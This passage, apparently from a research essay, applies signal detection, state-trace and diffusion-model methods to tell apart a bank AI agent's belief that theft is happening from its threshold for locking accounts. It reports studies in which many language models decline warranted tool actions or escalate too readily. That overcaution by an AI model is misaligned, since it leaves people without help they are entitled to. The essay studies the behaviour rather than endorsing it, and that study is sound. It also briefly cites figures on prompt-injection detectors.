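|---|---|---|---|
| A: holiday booking added | −2 | 50% | 0% |
| Original log | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| B: large transfer added | 2 | 100% | 50% |

The holiday booking cuts remarks by 48 percentage points and locks by 2. The transfer raises locks by 48 points and remarks by 2. With 20 runs per condition, nobody would notice a change of 2 points, and the result would look like a clear double dissociation even though only one thing inside the agent changed. More runs would reveal the small changes in this example, but steeper curves could make them as small as we like.

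State-trace analysis avoids the trap by using the order of the changes and ignoring their size. The tester plots one measure against the other, with a point for each condition. If both measures depend on a single variable and always rise with it, the points must fall on one rising curve. The three conditions in the table do, because they rank in the same order by number of remarks as by number of locks.

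Suppose that an instruction to protect customers produces remarks in 80% of runs and locks in 20%. Both rates are higher than in condition A, but compared with the original log, remarks have fallen and locks have risen. No single rising curve passes through all these points. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a reversed association. They returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (*Cortex*, 2003), and in the same issue Kadlec and van Rooij accepted reversed association as sufficient grounds for inferring at least two processes.

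The bank could use the same idea to compare two versions of its agent. It would run both on logs that range from harmless to alarming and plot, for each version, how often it locks against how often it makes a remark. If the update changed only the threat belief, each log's point would move along the old curve. If it lowered only the threshold for locking, the new curve would lie above the old one. For example, on logs where each version makes a remark in 80% of runs, the old version might lock in 10% and the new one in 40%. A higher belief alone can't explain that gap, because it would also have produced more remarks. The comparison works only where the curves overlap, so the bank needs logs on which the two versions make remarks about equally often.

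Even a clear gap between the two measures doesn't identify the second variable. The new version might be more suspicious and also more reluctant to voice suspicion, while its threshold for locking accounts hasn't changed. The method also depends on both measures always rising with the hidden variable. If an agent comments on mildly suspicious logs but locks the worst accounts without commenting, suspicion alone would produce a reversed association between the two measures.

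### Parts that can be changed separately

*Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures* (Sternberg, 2001) offers a more practical standard for dividing up a mental process. Two parts of the process are separately modifiable if one factor changes the first without affecting the second, and another factor changes the second without affecting the first. The parts needn't be in different places. This is nearly the right standard for the bank's purposes, because a developer who can correct the threshold without changing the belief has a usable fix even if both depend on the same weights.

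Sternberg distinguishes pure measures, each of which reflects one part, from composite measures, which reflect several. With pure measures, the test is the double dissociation. Composite measures need an extra assumption about how the parts combine. Reaction time is the classic composite measure. If a person completes one mental stage and then another, the total time is the sum of the two, so two factors that each slow a different stage should together cause a delay equal to the sum of their separate delays.

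The lock rate is a composite measure, and Smolin and Wilder's curves give a rule for how its parts combine. On their account, the log-odds of locking are the sum of a term for the action and a term for the belief, so separate effects on the two terms should multiply the odds. Suppose the agent normally locks 10% of a set of accounts (odds of 1 to 9). Documents about fraud alone raise the rate from 10% to 25% (1 to 3), which multiplies the odds by 3. An instruction to lock sooner alone raises it from 10% to 20% (1 to 4), which multiplies the odds by 2.25. With both in place, the odds should be 1/9 × 3 × 2.25 = 0.75, which is a lock rate of 43%.

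If the bank had added percentage points instead of multiplying odds, it would have predicted 35% and taken a result of 43% as evidence that the two manipulations interfere with each other, so the conclusion depends on the scale. Even on the odds scale, a result of 43% would be weak evidence that one manipulation changes the belief and the other the threshold, because two independent pieces of evidence about theft, both acting only on the belief, would multiply the odds in the same way. The combination test can show that a proposed division is wrong, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the two causes are belief and threshold, since other pairs of causes would also fit.

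Sternberg also distinguishes decomposing one process from comparing different tasks. Asking for a probability and offering a lock are different tasks that may differ in many ways besides the part that interests the bank, such as whether the answer is a number or a tool command. Changing the evidence and the costs within the locking task avoids some of these differences, but the bank still has only a composite measure.

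### Damage to a network without modules

*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the view of the mind that once made double dissociations seem decisive. On that view, the mind was a set of discrete components, each with its own function, connected by pathways, and a brain injury could sometimes damage one component and spare the rest. Researchers could use neural networks to test the inference from a double dissociation to separate components, because they had built the networks and knew their structure.

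Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) used a connectionist network, a neural network meant as a model of human thought, to imitate the two kinds of reading patient. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that the network learned to turn a word's spelling into a set of features that stood for its meaning. Feed-forward connections carried information from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back so that the network could settle on a stable answer. Plaut gave concrete words more features than abstract ones, so concrete words got more help from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

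Plaut's network used both its feed-forward and its recurrent connections to read every word, and had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Yet damaging the feed-forward connections impaired its reading of abstract words more, while damaging the recurrent connections impaired its reading of concrete words more. A neuropsychologist who saw only the reading scores might have inferred a module for each kind of word.

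Defenders of double dissociations can fairly reply that Plaut's network was not uniform. It had two sets of connections that did different jobs, and the double dissociation depended on that difference. On this view, a double dissociation shows that a system has separate parts of some kind, and the mistake is to name those parts after the two tests. But random damage to either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit, so even the link between a deficit and a location in the network held only on average.

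Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with one route and one mechanism, and argue that these were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a developer fine-tunes 200 copies of the bank's agent that differ only by chance, through their random seeds. At the usual 5% level, about five copies will show reports that rose unusually far relative to locks, and about five will show the reverse. Picking one copy from each group produces a double dissociation. The remedy is to choose the manipulations in advance and repeat each one with several seeds.

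Double dissociations can also mislead when a system is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal what its modules are. The pattern of faults depends on how the parts are wired together as well as on what each part does.

These cautions also apply to transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. In each layer of a transformer, one set of components moves information between positions in the text and another transforms the information at each position. Both read from and add to the same running vector. Each task draws on many components, which can each take part in many other tasks. Fine-tuning typically changes many weights at once, so it is much less targeted than cutting one set of connections in Plaut's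 network.

For a transformer, a repeatable double dissociation is good evidence that a developer can change two outputs separately, but weak evidence that the network has separate parts for belief and the threshold. The same distinction applies to the double dissociation that researchers have claimed between a chat model's judgement that a request is harmful and its refusal to help. A failure to dissociate two outputs is even weaker evidence about internal structure, because fine-tuning aimed at one function could also affect the other. That would change both measures even if the network computed belief and threshold quite differently.

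### Race and the decision to shoot

Research on simulated shootings shows how much a conclusion can depend on the assumed structure. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, built a video game in which a man suddenly appears in a photograph of a street or station, holding either a gun or something harmless such as a phone. The player must press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within a fraction of a second. Half the men are Black and half are white. Shooting an armed man earns 10 points and holding fire on an unarmed man earns 5. Shooting an unarmed man loses 20 points and failing to shoot an armed one loses 40. A player who cares only about points should, by the threshold formula, shoot when the chance of a gun is above one in three, whatever the man's race.

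In Correll and colleagues' second experiment, 44 students had 630 milliseconds to respond to each of 80 images. The researchers dropped five students who were too slow too often, and six images that produced unusually many errors. Per 20 images of each type, the remaining students failed to shoot an average of 2.46 armed white men and 1.48 armed Black men, and shot 2.40 unarmed white men and 3.29 unarmed Black men. The difference for unarmed men was not significant when all the images were included. Sensitivity, d', was almost identical, at 2.47 for white men and 2.48 for Black men, but the criterion, c, was 0.03 for white men and −0.24 for Black men.

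Correll and colleagues first describe this result as a lower threshold for shooting Black men. In their general discussion they are less certain, because players may instead have applied one standard to everyone and seen the same object as more gun-like in a Black man's hand. Signal detection theory can't separate these two explanations, just as it can't for the Müller-Lyer illusion. Correll and colleagues prefer the second because it also fits earlier experiments in which people only had to identify objects.

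Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, used a diffusion model, which has more structure than signal detection theory. In this model, evidence builds up over time from a starting point between two boundaries, "shoot" and "don't shoot", and the player responds when it reaches either one. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the build-up. A starting point nearer the "shoot" boundary represents a readiness to shoot before any evidence arrives, and a wider gap between the boundaries represents more caution about either answer. A fourth quantity covers the time taken to see the image and press the button. The model has to predict response times as well as choices, so it uses information that signal detection theory leaves out.

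Pleskac and colleagues fitted the model to data from four studies of 56, 116, 38 and 108 white students, with time limits between 630 and 850 milliseconds. If players were simply readier to shoot Black men, the starting point should have been closer to "shoot" for Black men. Across the four studies it differed by −0.003 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02). The drift towards "shoot" for armed men was faster when the man was Black, by 0.19 (interval 0.01 to 0.39), about a quarter of the spread between players. For unarmed men the difference was 0.13, and the interval included zero. Players also set the boundaries slightly further apart for Black men, perhaps because they were trying to avoid a biased mistake.

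The same behaviour thus seemed to come from a shifted criterion under one model and from biased evidence under the other. One of Pleskac and colleagues' manipulations helps to show which model to trust. They blurred the objects in half of the images given to the group of 38, which made the objects harder to see without changing the points. Players failed to shoot 13% of armed men when the guns were blurred and 9% when they were clear. They shot 10% of unarmed men when the objects were blurred and 12% when they were clear. Because both changes meant fewer shots, the blur appeared in the signal detection analysis as a rise of 0.15 in the criterion, with no clear change in sensitivity. Taken at face value, that result means that blurring a photograph makes people more reluctant to shoot. In the diffusion model, the blur instead weakened the evidence from the guns, which fits with their being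 harder to see.

The diffusion model also has weak points. Pleskac and colleagues simulated data with known differences, and their analysis identified the right difference more than 92% of the time and never identified a wrong one. But they generated those data from the diffusion model, so the check can't show that people decide in this way. Selective influence failed in their data too. A longer time limit should mainly make players more cautious. Players with the longer limit did have wider boundaries, but they also had stronger drift and spent about 53 milliseconds more on processes outside the decision. Some of this may reflect differences between the groups of students.

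The design of the game also matters, because a player learns the man's race at the same moment as he sees the object, which leaves little chance for race to affect the starting point. Pleskac and colleagues note that an officer who hears a description over the radio might well start with a bias. A later study, *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, tested 659 Milwaukee officers with video scenarios and realistic handgun responses. Officers were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects did not behave antagonistically. In the model, the difference again came from the build-up of evidence and not from an initial bias to shoot.

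Even a difference in drift doesn't settle whether the players' beliefs differed. The players may have treated race itself as evidence of danger, or they may have judged the objects alike but required less resemblance to a gun before they counted it as a reason to shoot a Black man. Pleskac and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish these explanations. The richer model ruled out one kind of readiness to shoot, but the difference in drift could still reflect either another kind or a difference in belief.

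Testers of language models can't borrow the method directly. When a model answers a given prompt with a single word, the network does the same amount of computation whichever word it picks, so there is no variation in response time to analyse. A model that reasons in writing before it acts can take more or less time, but a longer text doesn't necessarily mean weaker evidence.

### What each result leaves open

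The bank's test of an update has nine possible outcomes, since the reported probabilities and the locks can each rise, fall or stay the same. The table lists five, and reversing the directions in the first four gives the other four. Each row assumes that the bank used the same accounts and prompts for both versions.

| Reported chance of theft | Locks | Causes that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | The threat belief rose. Or the threshold for locking fell and the agent also began to state higher numbers. Or the belief rose and the threshold fell together. |
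| Rises | No change found | The belief rose, but too little to carry many accounts past the threshold. Or the threshold rose with it. Or only the agent's way of stating probabilities changed. Or the locks don't depend on the belief that the agent reports. Or the test had too few runs. |
| No change found | Rise | The threshold fell, because the agent gives more weight to theft or less to wrongful locks. Or the belief rose and the reports failed to follow, for instance because the agent repeats a stock figure. Or the agent learned to lock at certain words, whatever the risk. |
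| Falls | Rise | The threshold fell by enough to outweigh a lower belief. Or the belief rose while the agent learned to sound reassuring. Or the reports and the locks draw on different internal states. |
| No change found | No change found | Neither cause changed. Or the belief and the threshold both rose, their effects on the locks cancelled out, and the reports failed to follow. Or the accounts were too clear-cut, or the runs too few, to reveal a change. |

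## Experiments that vary the evidence and the stakes

That table leaves many causes open because the bank only compared two versions of its agent on existing accounts. A tester can rule out more causes by building the cases and changing them in known steps. For example, the bank could take a harmless log, add signs of theft one at a time, and plot how often the agent locks the account at each step. If the agent responds to the signs, the points will follow a rising curve. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the place where it crosses 50% is the criterion.

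The tester has to set the evidence scale without consulting the model, or the criteria of two models will be on different scales. Every step on the scale should also require the same background knowledge. If only the most suspicious logs mention a SIM swap (a trick for taking over someone's phone number), an agent that knows nothing about SIM swaps will look reluctant to lock the account.

### Evidence computed by rule

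Dong and colleagues meet both conditions with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about tools. Each question describes a situation, gives the goal of returning it to normal and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. The questions come in groups of four that cross two tools with two states. One group asks about a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, each in a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Both humidifier questions require the same knowledge of what a humidifier does. A model that approves of the humidifier in both rooms gets one of those two questions wrong.

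A rule computes the answers. It gives the room a whole number v, where 0 is normal, −2 is very dry and +3 is dangerously wet. A tool changes that number by t. The evidence score is the distance by which the tool brings the room closer to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

The humidifier adds 2, which takes the dry room from −2 to 0 (a score of +2) and the wet room from 3 to 5 (a score of −2). The dehumidifier subtracts 3, so it scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one. The correct answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero.

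Language models labelled the direction and strength of each tool, and nobody checked the questions one by one. When a model not involved in the build relabelled 150 tools, it chose the same strength for only two-thirds. Dong and colleagues therefore changed labels at random at the rate of disagreement and repeated the analysis. This moved the criteria towards acting by about 0.2 on average, so mistakes of this kind can't explain the reluctance they report.

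For each model they fitted the curve

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope a is the model's sensitivity and τ is its criterion. With a = 0.5 and τ = 0, a model answers Yes to 73% of questions that score +2 and 27% of those that score −2. If τ rises to 2, these shares fall to 50% and 12%.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models, 39 of them without written reasoning. For 21 of the 39, the estimated criterion was precise and fell within the range of the scores. Of those 21 models, 18 were conservative, meaning they said Yes less often than the rule prescribed. Sensitivity mostly grew with size within a model family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Sensitivity also correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other benchmarks of when to act.

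Size doesn't set the criterion in the same way. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Their accuracies were close, at 61% and 64%, but the first approved about 44% of the warranted actions and 22% of the unwarranted ones, while the second approved about 76% and 48%. A model's criterion on FLIPACT is also a poor predictor of its criterion elsewhere, so a bank couldn't use it to judge how readily its agent would lock accounts. Across 18 models, the correlation with the criterion on When2Call, a benchmark about calling software tools, was −0.01.

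The curve also fits less well than the formula suggests. These are the median shares of Yes answers across the 21 models:

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of Yes answers changes in one step, between −1 and 0, and is roughly flat on either side. Models respond to whether a tool pushes in the right direction and hardly at all to how much it helps. The questions at zero all involve a tool that slightly overshoots, which models accept about as often as a tool that works. In 9 of the 21 models the share of Yes answers never reaches half, so τ is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, although the data do not. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the models' ranking by τ.

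This reluctance is odd because a model that was simply waiting for stronger evidence should say Yes to nearly everything at +3. The answers aren't random either, because the nine models that answered every question twice, with different random seeds, gave the same answer to at least 93% of the questions. The typical model consistently approves of some helpful tools and rejects others, for reasons that the score doesn't capture.

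### Reluctance to act, or a liking for "No"

One possible reason is that a model favours the word "No" whatever the question, which would make it look conservative on any test where Yes means act. Dong and colleagues checked for this by asking 16 of the models the same questions in reverse, for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No meant act. A model that is reluctant to act should answer Yes more often to the reversed question, while one that favours "No" should answer No to both.

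Let b be the preference for "No" and τ_d the criterion without that preference. The original wording gives a criterion of τ_d + b, and the reversed wording gives τ_d − b once the answers are recoded as "act" or "don't act". So τ_d is half the sum of the two criteria, and b is half their difference. Qwen3.5-27B had a criterion of +3.07 under the original wording and about −3.4 under the reversed ones, which gives a b of 3.24 and a τ_d of −0.17. Nearly all of its apparent reluctance to act came from its preference for "No". The same was true of two other Qwen3.5 models and of GLM-4-32B. The other twelve models stayed conservative after the correction, though two of them had no usable curve under any reversed wording. Phi-4's criterion rose from +1.45 to +2.19 because it slightly preferred "Yes".

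Any yes-or-no safety test could use this check. If the bank's new agent says Yes more often both to "Should I lock this account?" and to "Should I leave this account open?", the update has made it more likely to answer Yes whichever action the question proposes.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues tested whether the criterion can move while sensitivity stays the same. They trained a probe to predict each model's own Yes or No from its activations, then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model worked through When2Call, a benchmark in which a model chooses between calling a tool, asking for a missing detail, declining and answering directly. The more conservative Mistral release called a tool in 37% of cases without steering and 55% with it. Its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, since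 it gained correct calls but lost correct refusals to call.

Almost any disturbance might make a model more willing to act, so the researchers compared the shift from their direction with the shifts from random vectors of the same length. They also removed the components their direction shared with known directions for refusal, flattery and general engagement. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 passed both controls.

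Steering does not change a model's weights. To build the shift into the weights, they used distillation, training four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies. They separately trained the same four models on the correct answers. The table shows the results on questions not used in training.

| Model | Sensitivity at first | After distillation | After training on answers | Criterion at first | After distillation | After training on answers |
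|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation moved the criterion towards acting in all four models, although the change in gemma-3-12b fell just short of significance. No change in sensitivity was significant, but an equivalence test confirmed that it stayed the same in only two models. Distilling from a copy steered with a random vector moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Since a random vector of equal length disturbs the answers much less, Dong and colleagues also tried longer random vectors in the steered copies themselves. These either barely moved the criterion or made the model give the same answer every time.

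Training on the correct answers changed both sensitivity and the criterion. It raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, while training on shuffled answers lowered it. The two kinds of training therefore don't make a double dissociation, because one changes the criterion with no detectable change in sensitivity and the other changes both. The change in both is unsurprising, since a model that learns the right answers has to learn where to set its threshold for answering Yes. The gain in sensitivity didn't carry over reliably to other benchmarks.

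Most of the shift after distillation was a new preference for the word "Yes". The share of questions on which the distilled Qwen3-8B acted rose by 30 percentage points under the original wording but fell by 11 points under the reversed wordings. An increase in readiness to act alone would have raised both figures. Splitting the change as before attributes about 9 points to readiness and 20 points to the preference for "Yes". This word preference accounts for 57% to 71% of the rise in three of the models and all of it in gemma-3-12b.

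However, the distilled models also acted more on benchmarks where no answer contains the word "Yes". For comparison, Dong and colleagues distilled two models from copies in which they had only raised the probability of "Yes". On the benchmarks without a "Yes", these two models shifted less towards acting than the models distilled from steered copies did. In Qwen3-8B the shift was still half to three-quarters as large, so training a model to say "Yes" more often can make it more ready to act in general.

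### A pessimist looks like a reluctant model

None of this separates a low opinion of the tools from a high standard for using them, for the same reason that the bank's locks couldn't separate belief from threshold. A pessimistic model that scores every tool 2 points too low and approves any it scores above zero gives the same curve as a reluctant model that scores tools accurately but approves only those above 2. Holding the required knowledge fixed doesn't help, because the pessimistic model makes the same error on all four questions in a group.

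Underrating would look different if the model halved every score, treating +2 as +1 and −2 as −1. If it approved anything above zero, its curve would still cross 50% at zero but be half as steep. The model would appear to have poor sensitivity and no reluctance.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of the same result for an agent that can either carry out its own decision or pass the decision to a human. If the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least τ*, and it overestimates that chance by μ, it behaves as though its threshold were τ* − μ. An agent that underestimates its chance of being right passes too many cases to the human and looks timid.

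FLIPACT offers reasons to take the pessimistic reading seriously. Its scoring rule ignores side effects, so a rivet gun scores +2 on a joint that is very loose and coming apart. Qwen3.5-27B rejected the rivet gun when answering without reasoning, perhaps because permanent rivets seemed a drastic repair, but approved it after reasoning. Over all the questions, reasoning lowered this model's criterion from +2.67 to +1.57 and left its sensitivity almost unchanged. Thinking about what a tool does could easily improve a model's opinion of it.

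Better evidence comes from JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true and produces no text. Dong and colleagues gave it statements such as "using the humidifier is a wise choice" and counted a probability above one half as approval. JEV had a conservative criterion of +1.35. Because it neither takes actions nor chooses between words, its conservatism must lie in the probabilities. The result from one system can't be generalised to the other 44, but it shows that low probabilities alone can produce the pattern.

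### Supplying the belief

A tester who doesn't know the model's belief can try to supply one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions about loans, hotel bookings, film ratings and whether a comment was toxic. Each prompt included a figure for the prediction's reliability, for example that 91% of applicants with a certain credit score had received loans. The model made its prediction, then either acted on it or escalated it to a human. A model's threshold on this scale is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

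The thresholds differed widely, even within a model family. GPT-5-mini began to act at an accuracy of about 53% and GPT-5-nano at 91%. The Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters began at 56%, and the one with 397 billion at 81%. Because every model received the same figures, these look like differences in willingness to act.

When a test states the probabilities, differences in how models act show different thresholds only if the models take those probabilities at face value. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. It describes open models that had to decide whether to give an answer, given a scoring rule and a stated probability that the answer was correct. Two of the model families gave their own estimate of that probability about as much weight as the stated one. An apparent difference in thresholds between such models could therefore be a difference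 in belief.

### Changing the stakes and nothing else

The opposite approach is to hold the evidence fixed and vary the consequences of mistakes. Changing only the consequences should shift the criterion but not sensitivity.

In Cacioli's experiment, changing the temperature affected measured sensitivity as well as the criterion, so it did not imitate a change in the criterion alone. He had registered his prediction in advance and would have counted a drift in sensitivity of up to 0.016 as no change, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Sensitivity rose by between 0.071 and 0.146.

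The analogy between temperature and payoffs fails because a person in a perception experiment sees the same image whatever the payoffs are, whereas a higher temperature changes the answer that the model then rates. The evidence scale, which was the probability a model gave to its own words, also had a flaw. Cacioli's models often gave a higher probability to their own wrong answers than to the correct answers they hadn't chosen, although random wrong answers were easy to tell from correct ones. The scale therefore measured fluency as well as truth. A score computed by rule avoids this problem.

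He also tried a system prompt that urged caution, which moved the criterion by 0.11 at most and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. He found that a chat version of Llama 3 had about the same sensitivity as the version without chat training but a criterion 0.48 lower, which he interprets as a change in response policy. By the argument about pessimists, however, chat training could equally have raised the model's own probability estimates for all its answers.

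Stating costs explicitly sometimes works better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so the right threshold for acting was a 75% chance of being correct. Stating the costs raised the smaller Qwen3.5 model's share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Letting it reason without telling it the costs left the share at 62%, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with costs alone and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, raising the stated threshold by 40 percentage points raised the effective threshold by only 7 to 31 points in two model families and lowered it in a third.

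*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes much further in a medical safety test. Eighteen configurations of six models decided whether to send patients to an emergency department in 1,248 written cases. The prompts described a missed emergency as anything from a hundredth as serious as an unnecessary referral to a hundred times as serious. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed these instructions closely over most of that range. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted theirs when reasoning was off or at its minimum.

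Although the patients stayed the same, the costs may not explain the whole change. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability of an emergency in a separate prompt that didn't mention costs. If the sentence about missed emergencies also made the patients seem sicker, the analysis would count that as a change in the weight of the costs. The tester can easily fix this by asking for the probability again with the cost sentence in place.

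*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) applies the idea to whistleblowing. The scenarios vary how serious a crime is and how close the model's character is to the person who committed it. The model answers separate questions about what is right, what a person would do and what it would decide itself. Neither factor should affect the probability that the crime took place, though a model might find a serious accusation against a close friend harder to believe.

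### Changing how common the threat is

Base rates are the natural way to change a threat belief, because they raise or lower the probability of a threat without changing the case itself. Safety tests often use them only to calculate results. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of the best-scoring detector's alarms were correct. That fell to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. The detector was the same throughout, and nobody told it the rate. These figures show how rare a threat can become before a fixed threshold produces too many false alarms, but not whether a model would adjust to the change in rate.

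Models respond to how often harmful content appears. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a test in which harmful sentences made up between 5% and 50% of a long prompt. As the share rose, models found more of the harmful sentences and also became more inclined to call sentences harmful. A larger proportion of the sentences they flagged were actually harmful, but a rising share of harmful sentences would produce that result even if the model did not change, as the injection detectors show.

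Stating the rate in the prompt is less reliable. Laubrock had models judge whether texts came from an AI and told them how common AI texts were. Models without post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) shifted their judgements by only 6% to 51% of the amount the stated rate called for. After post-training, five of six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the amount called for, and the figure depended on the wording. Some of the excess arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme judgements in general. An update could therefore make the bank's agent react more strongly to the sentence "theft is common this month" without changing how it judges any particular log.

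### A crossed design for threats

The bank can combine these pieces in one experiment by varying the strength of the signs, the stated rate of theft, the stated costs and the available action, and testing both versions of the agent on every combination.

The bank first uses its records to calculate a pattern's strength as evidence, which is its frequency among stolen accounts divided by its frequency among harmless ones. The bank could then write logs with strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 12, 49 and 196. If 2% of accounts are stolen (odds of 1 to 49), a log of strength 12 raises the probability of theft to about 20%, and a log of strength 49 raises it to 50%.

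Each prompt then states that 2% of accounts are stolen, states that 7.5% are, or gives no rate. It also states that a wrongful lock is as bad as an ignored theft, states that it is four times as bad, or doesn't say how bad either error is. An irrelevant sentence of the same length should replace any omitted information. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses such fillers, about administrative details, so that prompts with and without stated stakes are equally long and specific.

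Finally, each prompt offers only one of three actions: locking the account, sending a warning or raising the spending limit. They are offered separately because adding options can change a model's criterion. On When2Call, JEV's criterion was −1.15 when it judged whether to call a tool and +0.02 when it could also choose to ask a question. The design has 189 combinations, so 100 logs for each would take 18,900 runs per version.

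If, as before, the old version locks at a probability of 50%, warns at 10%, raises limits only below 5%, and puts the rate of theft at 2% of accounts, it should lock from strength 49, warn from strength 5.4 and raise limits below strength 2.6. Stating a rate of 7.5% multiplies the odds of theft by 4, so all three strengths should fall to a quarter of those values. Stating that a wrongful lock costs four times as much should raise the strength needed for a lock to 196 and leave the other two unchanged.

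These two predictions test the experiment itself. If a higher stated rate doesn't change the number of locks, the agent isn't using the rate. If the sentence about wrongful locks also reduces the warnings, the agent has probably taken it as a hint that theft is rare, and selective influence has failed.

The next table gives predictions for the new version when the prompt states neither the rate nor the costs. The last column gives the prompt change that should make the two versions behave alike again.

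| What the update did | Locks from strength | Warns from strength | Raises limits below strength | Change that should remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 5.4 | 2.6 | None needed |
| Agent assumes the odds of theft are four times higher | 12 | 1.4 | 0.6 | State the rate of theft |
| Agent reads every log as four times more suspicious | 12 | 1.4 | 0.6 | None |
| Agent gives each sign 1.5 times the weight (in log-odds) | 13 | 3.1 | 1.9 | None |
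| Agent treats a wrongful lock as a quarter as costly | 12 | 5.4 | 2.6 | State the costs |
| Agent treats an ignored theft as four times as costly | 12 | 1.4 | 0.6 | State the costs |
| Agent uses any tool more readily | Lower | Lower | Higher | None |
| Agent prefers the word "Yes" | Lower | Lower | Higher | Reverse the question |

The locks alone are nearly useless for telling the updates apart, since five different ones bring the figure down to 12 or 13. The warnings identify the agent that has stopped caring about wrongful locks, and the spending limits identify an agent that just likes to use its tools. An agent that overweights each sign treats a neutral log exactly as the old version did but differs more as the signs get stronger, so its curves are steeper.

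An agent that overestimates how common theft is and one that overestimates the damage it does make the same choices whatever actions are available, so adding actions to the test can't tell them apart. Stating the true rate or the true costs can, because the first agent should return to normal when it learns the rate and the second when it learns the costs. This works only to the extent that the agent believes the prompt and uses the information correctly, and the experiments with stated rates and thresholds show that many models do neither very well.

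Even this design cannot distinguish an agent that reads every log as four times more suspicious from one that takes the stated costs into account but then gives theft four times the weight they call for. Both produce the same figures in every condition, so the tester needs some measure of the belief itself. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a way to use such a measure for models that predict the probability of a hazard. Instead of letting the model decide, the tester applies an outside rule that permits an action only if the predicted hazard is at or below a set level. Keeping the level chosen for the model before training shows how its changed probabilities affect decisions, and choosing a new level for each model shows how much of the damage a different threshold can repair. The bank could ask both versions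 for the probability of theft and lock every account where it is 50% or more. Any difference in locks must then come from the probabilities they report.

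## Pairing a model's reported probabilities with its choices

When an outside rule decides which accounts to lock, the agent's own threshold does not affect the comparison. To measure that threshold as well, the bank can let the agent decide and compare its decisions with its reported probabilities. The bank shows the agent each log in two fresh conversations. In one it asks for the probability of theft, and in the other it gives the agent the option to lock the account. The agent's threshold, at least on the scale of its own reports, is the reported probability at which it locks the account half the time.

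Yamin and colleagues keep the two conversations separate because people who have just stated a belief may act differently for having stated it. A language model carries nothing over from one fresh conversation to another, so neither answer can influence the other. But Smolin and Wilder found that a model's belief changes meaningfully as it reasons, so a model that reasons in writing about the same log in two separate conversations may reach different beliefs. They copied conversations after an initial stretch of reasoning and measured the belief in each copy. The bank could similarly let its agent reason once, copy the conversation, then ask for a probability in one copy and offer the lock in the other.

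The comparison is useful only if the report is the belief behind the lock.

### Two tests of a report

Yamin and colleagues' independence test checks whether the agent's actions reveal knowledge that its reports leave out. Suppose the agent reports 30% for 300 accounts, of which 90 are stolen, and locks 100 of them. If the report contains everything the agent knows about theft, something unrelated to theft must determine which 100 it locks, so about 30 of those should be stolen. If 50 are stolen, compared with 40 of the 200 it left open, the agent has used signs of theft that its report doesn't reflect. In symbols, the test requires

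a ⊥ θ | p_E(x)

where x is the log, p_E(x) is the elicited probability, a is the action and θ is the truth (1 for stolen, 0 for harmless). Among cases with the same report, the action and the truth must be statistically independent. The reports needn't be accurate. An agent that says 30% when the true rate is 10% can still pass.

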